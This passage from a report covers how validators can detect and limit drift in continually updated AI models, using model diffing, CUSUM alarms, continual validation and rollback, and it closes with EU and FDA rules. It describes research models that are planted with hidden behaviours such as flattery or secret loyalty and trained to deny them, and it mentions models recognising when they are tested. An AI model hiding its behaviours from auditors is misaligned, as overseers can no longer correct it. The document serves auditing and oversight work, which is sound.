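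| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The ranking worked well for SPM, less well for most of the others, and not at all by this measure for DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Even for SPM, it predicted how much images changed better than whether they got worse, since images for the high-drift words scored higher on Q-Eval than those for the low-drift words. Laria and colleagues did not check whether the flagged words matched the classes that lost accuracy, such as the one that fell by 18.9 points under SPM. A validator can therefore reasonably use DriftScope to choose what to inspect, but still has to do the inspection.

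The search needs no real images for comparison, which helps when no collection covers every concept, but it does need both checkpoints. The paper describes the tool as needing no internals beyond attention maps. However, a validator who can see only the model's outputs could obtain neither the maps nor the gradients.

### Comparing the internal features of language models

For language models, the closest equivalent is model diffing, which compares the versions' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads each token. Like the sparse autoencoder described earlier, a crosscoder breaks these numbers down into features that ideally correspond to recognisable concepts, but it learns one list of features for both versions at once:

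old activations ≈ Σ zᵢ × dᵢ(old)

new activations ≈ Σ zᵢ × dᵢ(new)

Here zᵢ is how strongly feature i is present in a piece of text. Each feature has two directions, dᵢ(old) and dᵢ(new), which describe how it appears in each version. To find features that belong mainly to the new version, the validator compares their lengths:

share = length of dᵢ(new) ⁄ [length of dᵢ(new) + length of dᵢ(old)]

A share of 0.5 means both versions use the feature equally. If the length is 3 in the new version and 1 in the old, the share is 0.75. A feature found only in the new version has a share of 1. The validator can then read the texts in which the feature is strongest. They can also add the feature's direction to the model's activations (steering) to see how the model's behaviour changes.

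Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the rare or subtle changes a validator is looking for. They are trained to reproduce the activations accurately with a limited number of features, and missing one of these changes adds little to the error. Most of their features therefore represent what the versions have in common.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some features for each model alone. On artificial data with 102 known differences, this method found more of the differences but also raised more false alarms. They consider the extra false alarms acceptable in safety work, where missing a change does more harm than checking a false alarm. The false alarms are harder to accept with 1,752 comparisons a year than with one.

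In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) also trained the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two versions' activations, using only features it did not treat as shared. They tested it on ten models with planted changes, including false information about baking and a tendency to give bad medical advice. Their method found a feature that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten models, while older crosscoders found one in four to six.

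There is less evidence on false findings. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but their calculation counts planted changes that a method missed, which are false negatives. More usefully, they compared two identical copies of a model, and every feature reserved for differences had a share between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. A harmless update would have been a harder test, because it would have changed the weights. In most of the ten models, only the top-ranked of the three features they examined affected the planted behaviour.

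Fine-tuning can also cause false findings by rotating the direction that represents a concept, which makes an old feature look new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore advises treating a feature as a hypothesis if it seems to exist in only one version of the model.

A simpler method needs no crosscoder. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged the difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. When they added a multiple of that average to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data, even when the prompt was about something else. For instance, a model trained to express a love of cats included a cat in a joke about a barista and a physicist.

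### How often these methods find a planted change

The evaluations differ too much for a ranking, but together they show what kind of change each method can find.

| Evaluation | What the auditor had | Planted changes | Found | Evidence on false findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | Outputs of both versions | 36 personas, added by prompt | All 36 | Correction limits the expected share to 5% |
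| Kempf and colleagues | Outputs of both versions | 2 fine-tuned behaviours | 1 | New prompts test each finding |
| Kassem and colleagues | Weights of both versions | 10 fine-tuned behaviours | 10 | None stood out between identical copies |
| Minder and colleagues | Weights of both versions | 33 fine-tuned models | 91% broadly, 30% in detail | One description per model, so a wrong one counts as a miss |

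Minder and colleagues gave their results to an investigator, a language model that could also send five prompts to both versions. The best investigator without access to the activations identified the broad purpose of the training in 39% of the models and the details in 1%, even with 50 prompts.

That is a large advantage for weight access, but it depends on narrow training. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removes the traces, and ordinary chat training left few or none. The method might work well on a contract-analysis tool that learns from one firm's documents, but poorly on a product like Composer.

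Auditors do much worse when they have only the current version. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them to deny these behaviours when asked. An automated investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that read the model's activations were less effective than this one. Since the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right, the scores do not measure how many false findings it produced.

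The contrast with Minder and colleagues' results suggests that having the old version helps a great deal, but the comparison is imperfect because the planted behaviours, training and scoring all differed.

### Running the methods on every update

Cost is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Pope and colleagues used language models that cost about $0.09 for each difference proposed and tested, so checking 200 groups of prompts, as they did, costs about $18 per comparison. Generating the answers would add roughly $50 to $240 at GPT-4.1's prices, so checking every release of a model like Composer would cost between $110,000 and $450,000 a year. Pope and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method for occasional audits rather than live monitoring.

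Delta-Crosscoder uses about 200 million tokens per comparison. Under the earlier assumptions, running them through both versions of a trillion-weight model takes about 18 GPU-hours and costs $36. Doing this for every release would cost about $62,000 a year. Training the crosscoder should add little, though no model in that study had more than 9 billion weights. Staff time will probably cost more, because someone has to decide whether each flagged feature matters. Averaging activations over the first few tokens costs almost nothing. Laria and colleagues give no price for DriftScope, but they call it computationally intensive, and it needs 500 searches for each adapted model.

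It is less clear whether these methods would work on a model that changes a little every few hours. None of the evaluations above followed a model through a long series of small updates. Pope and colleagues made their ten edits one after another, but compared only the first and last versions. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track when the model began to recognise that it was being tested. That is closer to what a validator needs, but Anthropic was tracking one behaviour that it already knew to look for.

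To catch gradual drift, the validator has to compare each release with the validated version, but the list of harmless differences then grows with every update. Minder and colleagues report an encouraging result. They compared some of their fine-tuned models with the original model from before chat training, so that the planted change was mixed with a much larger one, and their investigator did about as well as before. However, the narrow training came last, and it is unknown whether it would still show after hundreds of further updates on other data.

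### Why the validator needs the old version

A validator who has saved the validated version's answers can compare slices without running that version again, but only on prompts chosen in advance. If an unexpected difference appears in June, investigating it means running new prompts on the version validated in January.

The weight-based methods cannot work from saved answers. DriftScope generates new prompts as it searches and needs gradients through both versions. Delta-Crosscoder runs each version on text generated by the other, so the validated version must process text that did not exist when the validator approved it.

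Storing the validated version of a trillion-weight model as a single BF16 copy costs about $25 a year at the price assumed earlier. A firm that overwrites that version to save the money can no longer find out what has changed since validation.

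## Deciding when a changed model must be validated again

If every change to the weights required a new validation, a model with a release every five hours would always be undergoing validation, so the validator needs a rule for which changes matter. The validator could set an alarm that goes off when the model starts to change unusually fast, or test every update before release and reject the bad ones. Either method has to work over thousands of updates, and a rule that is sound for one update can fail badly over a long series.

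### An alarm that adds up small excesses

Nagaraj proposes the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a standard method from industrial quality control. After each update, the firm's software measures the behavioural divergence δ between the new version and the previous one. It subtracts a reference value κ, the divergence expected from an ordinary update, and adds the result to a score C that cannot fall below zero:

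C₀ = 0

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + δₜ − κ)

The alarm goes off when C reaches a threshold h. Suppose κ is 0.002 nats and h is 0.005:

| Update | Divergence from previous version | Difference from κ | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.003 | +0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.004 | +0.002 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.004 | +0.002 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 0.003 | +0.001 | 0.005 |

The alarm goes off at the sixth update, although no single update exceeded 0.004 nats. A plain running total would eventually reach any threshold after years of ordinary updates. The CUSUM score avoids this because it falls back towards zero whenever the model changes less than expected.

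Nagaraj suggests two thresholds. At the lower one, the new version must go through 24 hours of shadow testing, running alongside the old version without customers relying on its answers. At the higher one, a person must approve the change.

The validator sets h by choosing how often to accept a false alarm. This is usually measured by the average run length, which is the average time until the alarm goes off when the model is changing only at its ordinary rate. The validator can simulate or replay long stretches of ordinary updates and raise h until the average run length is long enough. Nagaraj suggests 250 business days, or about a year, for the lower threshold. If the average were 250 updates instead, a model with a release every five hours would trigger about seven false alarms a year.

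A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. According to a classical theorem, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of all rules with the same long average run length. The theorem applies when the score adds up log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much better each observation fits a changed model than an unchanged one. Nagaraj's score adds up raw divergences instead, so he claims only that it is near-optimal.

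He tested the alarm on his 24-weight model, with κ at about 0.000048 nats and h at 0.005. It raised no false alarms in 150 simulated histories of 5,000 ordinary updates each. He then added a constant hidden shift to the weights from update 50 onwards. For shifts of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 per update, the alarm went off after 7, 1 and 0 further updates.

These delays are short because the shifts were large. The largest shift set off the alarm at once, so it must have caused a divergence of over 0.005 nats in a single update, more than 100 times the reference value. Even the smallest shift must have averaged about 14 times that value. CUSUM is meant to detect when a model suddenly starts to change much faster, and the experiment shows that it does so quickly.

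### Slow, steady drift

A model that keeps moving in one direction at an ordinary rate never sets off the alarm, and it can end up much further from the validated version than the individual divergences suggest. For small changes, divergence grows with the square of the distance. Suppose each update moves the model a distance s in the same direction, and F measures how sensitive its outputs are in that direction. Then:

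divergence after one update ≈ ½ × F × s²

divergence after n updates ≈ ½ × F × (n × s)² = n² × divergence after one update

If each of 100 such updates produces a version that diverges from the previous one by 0.00001 nats, the divergences add up to 0.001 nats. But the last version diverges from the validated one by about 100² × 0.00001, or 0.1 nats. On a reference set with a single yes-or-no question, the share of "yes" answers would fall roughly from 90% to 73%. With Nagaraj's settings, the CUSUM score would stay at zero. Even with a reference value of zero, it would reach only a fifth of the threshold. At one release every five hours, 100 updates take about three weeks.

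If the updates went in random directions instead, they would mostly cancel out, and the last version would diverge from the validated one by only about 0.001 nats. Training noise causes random changes like these. Pressure from users can push updates in a much more consistent direction, as with the hypothetical coding assistant that learns to refuse a little less each week.

As before, the remedy is to compare the current model directly with the validated version, now with a limit on the divergence. The steady drift above would cross a limit of 0.01 nats at the 32nd update, within a week. Nagaraj uses this comparison in the second part of his paper, on firms that hide their updates. There the validator keeps the reference set secret from the firm, but the comparison is just as useful when the firm is honest.

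CUSUM is still worth running on the divergence between consecutive versions, because it can warn of a sudden acceleration before the model reaches the limit. It would work badly on the divergence from the validated version. If a model settled at a small, acceptable distance, CUSUM would add that distance to the score after every update and eventually set off the alarm, even if the model changed no further.

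### Why testing each update is not enough

A validator can also test each update before release and keep the current version if the new one fails. But if each version only has to be about as good as the last, small undetected losses can add up over a long series of approvals. Medical regulators have had to consider this problem, known as bio-creep, because makers of diagnostic software want to improve their products after approval. In simulations, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules that did not control their error rates.

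Controlling each test's error rate separately still lets the chance of approving at least one harmful update grow with the number of updates. Suppose every proposed update is harmful and each test wrongly passes 5% of harmful updates. After 14 updates, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. At one update every five hours, 14 updates take about three days, and a wrong approval within a year is practically certain.

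Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, propose setting one error limit for the model's whole life. They apply it to AI agents that analyse studies and make a decision, such as whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. In this example, the agent should falsely claim that the two products are equivalent in at most 5% of studies where they are not.

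Their method, continual validation, treats each proposed update as follows:

1. The validator freezes the new version, so that nobody can adjust it to the test.
2. The validator simulates new studies in which the products are known to differ too much. These cover many scenarios, with different numbers of volunteers, for example, or different dropout rates.
3. The new version and a fixed reference analysis both decide every study, and the validator counts the false claims.
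4. From these counts, the validator calculates an upper confidence bound on the new version's rate of false claims. The firm may release the version only if the bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario.

The studies have to be new each time because a developer could otherwise fit the model to them. In the extreme case, a version could pass by reproducing the reference analysis on every stored study, even if it produced a false claim on every other study. The reference analysis stays the same, so small differences between successive versions cannot build up unnoticed. This is also the reason to compare a drifting model with its validated version.

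The bound is 4.52% instead of 5% because validation can go wrong. Sun and colleagues allow a 0.5% chance that a version above the bound ever passes, and assume that such a version might always make false claims. The total is then 4.52% + 0.5% × (1 − 4.52%), or about 5%.

### Sharing one error limit among all updates

To keep the lifetime chance of a wrong approval within a fixed total, the validator gives each update a share of it. Sun and colleagues use shares that shrink with the square of the update's number r:

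share of update r = total × 6 ⁄ (π² × r²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the shares never add up to more than the total, however many updates there are. Rejected updates also use up their share, because otherwise a developer could keep resubmitting until a bad version passed by luck.

Suppose a validator wants to be sure that a coding assistant complies with less than 1% of some kind of dangerous request, and approves an update only if it refuses every request in the test. A model that complied with 1% would pass a test of n requests with probability 0.99ⁿ. The test must be long enough to bring that probability down to the update's share. With a lifetime limit of 5%, this gives:

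| Update | Share of the 5% limit | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 348 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 806 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 1,265 |
| 1,752 | 0.00000099% | 1,834 |

After a year of releases every five hours, the allowed chance of a wrong approval is about one in 100 million, but the test is only about five times as long as the first. The number of requests grows with the logarithm of 1/share, because each further refusal multiplies the chance of wrongly passing the model by 0.99. The whole year takes about 2.9 million requests, which would cost about $5,000 at the GPT-4.1 prices used earlier, excluding the cost of judging the answers. A validator who knew there would be exactly 1,752 updates could give them equal shares, and each would need 1,042 requests.

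Longer tests also reject more good updates. A model that complied with only 0.1% of the requests would pass the first test 71% of the time but the last one 16% of the time. The validator could allow a few failures, but would then need more requests to reach the same certainty.

Sun and colleagues found the same slow growth in the number of simulated studies needed. If an update never makes a false claim that the reference analysis avoids, it needs 1,414 simulated studies per scenario as the first update and 4,050 as the thousandth. Updates that change more decisions need many more, and even the first needs about 11,900 if its added false claims use up half of the available margin.

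### Five rules for releasing an update

Sun and colleagues compared continual validation with four other rules. They used the agent for drug studies and another that decides from a 14-day trial whether an online shop should launch a new feature. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. Every rule went through 20 of these ten-round runs. The table shows the share of runs in which a rule allowed the release of at least one version with a rate of false claims or false launches above 5%.

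| Rule | How it decides | Drug studies | Shop features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | Releases every update | 100% | 60% |
| Improvement test | Releases an update if it appears to detect more real effects | 100% | 95% |
| Static benchmark | Tests every update on the same stored studies | 20% | 0% |
| Learn then Test | Tests a fixed list of versions once, before the first update | 0% | 0% |
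| Continual validation | Tests every update on new studies | 0% | 0% |

For shop features, checking only for improvement was worse than not checking, and one version launched useless features 81.7% of the time. An agent that says "yes" more readily detects more real effects but also makes more false claims, so selecting versions that detect more real effects tends to increase false claims too. A firm that releases whichever version its users prefer runs a similar risk.

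The static benchmark did well for shop features because all six updates that would have exceeded the 5% limit failed in scenarios the benchmark happened to include. In the drug studies, harmful updates failed in scenarios outside the benchmark. Learn then Test was safe but could not approve decision rules that the developer thought of later. Its final versions had 52% and 80% of the power an ideal selector would have reached, compared with 82% and 96% for continual validation.

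Continual validation also rejected few good updates. Of the 30 updates it rejected in the shop example, 28 exceeded the 4.52% bound. In one run, the developer proposed checking the data every day, which would have raised false launches to 17%. After the rejection, the developer devised a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence.

These results are good evidence that the statistical method works, but only indirect evidence that it works for models that change their weights. The updates altered settings and decision rules, and ordinary code did the final calculations, so huge numbers of tests could run without calling a language model. The method also needs test cases with known right answers. A validator can write any number of requests that a model should refuse, but it is much harder to know the right decision on a new kind of loan application.

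The guarantee covers only the scenarios in the test. In at least 666 of 690 other drug-study scenarios, the released versions stayed within 5%, and the worst result was 5.8%. This is reassuring, but the test scenarios can also become outdated as use of the model changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out a similar weakness in earlier methods that test updates on real data as they arrive. Those methods keep to their error limit only if the data always come from the same distribution, and the users of a self-adapting model may soon change.

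### Keeping the changes small or reversible

The simplest safeguard is rollback, which means putting a stored earlier version back into service. The firm only has to decide which version to restore. Going back to the validated version is safest, but it discards everything useful the model has learned since, so a firm may prefer the latest version that stayed within the tolerance. Rollback does not undo decisions that customers have already received or remove the cause of the problem. If users' ratings made the model flatter them, training the restored version on the same ratings will probably make it flatter them again.

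Scheduled inspections cover what is too expensive to test at every release, such as new prompts, human judgement and searches for side effects. Nagaraj recommends combining continuous monitoring with periodic inspection of the weights, although his formula for the interval fails because its limit on hidden drift is infinite. The arithmetic of steady drift offers a rough alternative:

updates between inspections = √(tolerance ⁄ divergence per update)

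With a tolerance of 0.1 nats and 0.00001 nats per update, the formula gives 100 updates, or three weeks at one release every five hours. If the changes were purely random, the square root would disappear and the answer would be 10,000 updates, or nearly six years. The validator rarely knows in advance which case applies, so it is safer to assume steady drift. It is also safer to count updates instead of days, because a firm can speed up its release loop at any time. The formula uses only divergence on the reference set, so the validator should inspect sooner if the model has begun to learn from a new kind of data.

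A firm can also avoid many changes to the weights by keeping new information in external memory. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that a deployed assistant has to learn on several timescales, and that changing the weights is the wrong solution for some of them. For instance, if a supplier often changes its returns policy, the assistant should look the policy up. People can then inspect the document and track its versions. But a document can be out of date, and someone can plant false information in the index.

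External memory also changes the system the validator must assess. Under continual validation, an agent whose memory keeps growing counts as a new version after each study, so Sun and colleagues require the memory to stay frozen between updates. And memory suits facts better than skills. Composer's training improved how it edits code, which a firm could hardly achieve by storing documents.

### Learning without changing the released file

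Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, describe a way to change a model's weights while leaving the approved file as it is. The method works on models that a developer has released in a 4-bit format, where each weight can take only 16 values, multiplied by a scale that it shares with its neighbours. Suppose three neighbouring values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The computer stores any weight between 0.35 and 0.45 as 0.4, and this range is the weight's cell. In-cell learning moves the weight only within its cell:

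weight in use = stored value + M × tanh(learned number)

M is the room on either side of the stored value, here 0.05. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push the weight out of its cell. With a learned number of 0.7, the weight in use is 0.43, which still rounds to 0.4. The learned changes are in a separate file, and subtracting them restores the original model exactly.

The method taught published 4-bit models from the Qwen3 and Gemma families 83–99% of a collection of real facts. In a longer test, a model with 8 billion weights learned six sets of facts in turn. After each set, rounding all 6.9 billion weights that the method constrained reproduced their values in the original file.

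But the model in use behaved differently. Over a cycle of six sets, its scores fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three general tests and by 13.7 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Keeping each weight in its cell does not by itself prevent serious damage. Liu and colleagues forced an update whose training had already failed into the cells, and the resulting model had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) of about 2 million, compared with 11 to 29 for the released model.

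Liu and colleagues do not claim that validating the released file also validates the updated model. Their method gives the validator a fixed baseline and a way to restore it exactly. The hash of the released file would stay the same even after the model in use had changed considerably, so the firm must also hash the file of learned changes.

The room in the cells also runs out. In the longer test, the share of new facts that the model learned fell from 76% for the first set to 38% for the last. The firm can restore the room by rounding the updated weights into a new 4-bit file. This rounding altered between 1% and 35% of the stored values but lowered average test accuracy by only 0.8 points. Most of the damage occurred earlier, while the model was learning, so a validator who waited for a new file before validating the model again would miss it.

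### What an earlier approval still covers

Updates affect some of the findings behind an approval more than others. A review of why the firm chose this type of model may remain sound for years. But a finding that the model refuses 98% of dangerous requests applies to the version the validator tested, and extends to a later version only if there is evidence that the behaviour has not changed too much. Goemans and colleagues warn that a model that was safe before release could become unsafe through continual learning, because malicious users feed it harmful data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

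A validator can approve a range of behaviour instead of a fixed set of weights. Ending every approval at the first change to the weights would be consistent, but approval of a model like Composer would then last five hours. To approve a range, the validator lists the findings on which the approval depends, sets a tolerance for each, and agrees with the firm on what happens when a later version falls outside it. The model can then keep learning within that range. This works only if the list is good, since nobody will notice a change in a behaviour that it omits. OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o, for example, did not include sycophancy.

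Such an agreement might look like this:

| What the tests show | What happens |
|---|---|
| All listed behaviours are within tolerance | The approval stands until the next inspection |
| CUSUM raises an alarm, but the model is still close to the validated version | The previous version stays in use while the validator examines the recent updates |
| A listed behaviour, or the total divergence, exceeds its limit | The firm rolls the model back, and the validator tests the affected behaviours again |
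| The firm changes the model's purpose, its rewards or the kind of data it learns from | The validator carries out a full validation |

The first row requires evidence that every listed behaviour is within its tolerance, and a test that finds no change is not enough. The last row needs no measurement, because such a change can undermine the reasons for choosing the tests and tolerances.

### What the law requires

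The bank guidance discussed earlier sets no threshold for validating a model again. The EU and the US medical regulator address changes after approval more directly, and both let a provider describe certain changes in advance.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a loan model wrongly rejects applicants from one district, its later training data will not show whether they would have repaid, so further training cannot correct the mistake and may reinforce it.

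Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system, which must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, must pass a new one after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, a change to the system or its performance does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

A provider can specify in advance what data the model will learn from, which tests each version must pass and how far its error rates may move, even though it cannot predict the weights after a year of learning. Such documentation would fit the exception reasonably well. A statement only that the model keeps learning probably would not, because it determines nothing about performance. For creditworthiness systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the procedure does not replace an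 independent validator.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before then. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, including credit, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that EU safety legislation covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) reports that, as of July, the European Commission had yet to issue several sets of guidelines, including some on risk management for high-risk systems.

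The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already accepts plans for future changes to medical devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to market the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance explains when a modification still needs a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding.

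The FDA's approach is closer to independent validation, because an outside body examines the plan before the changes begin. But it leaves the manufacturer to show that each update meets the plan, and the risk of a wrong approval still accumulates over a long series of updates. Sun and colleagues suggest continual validation as a statistical framework for these plans. The FDA's guidance applies only to medical devices, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary programming, so a bank that buys a self-adapting coding assistant will have to write its own limits on how the model may change into the contract.
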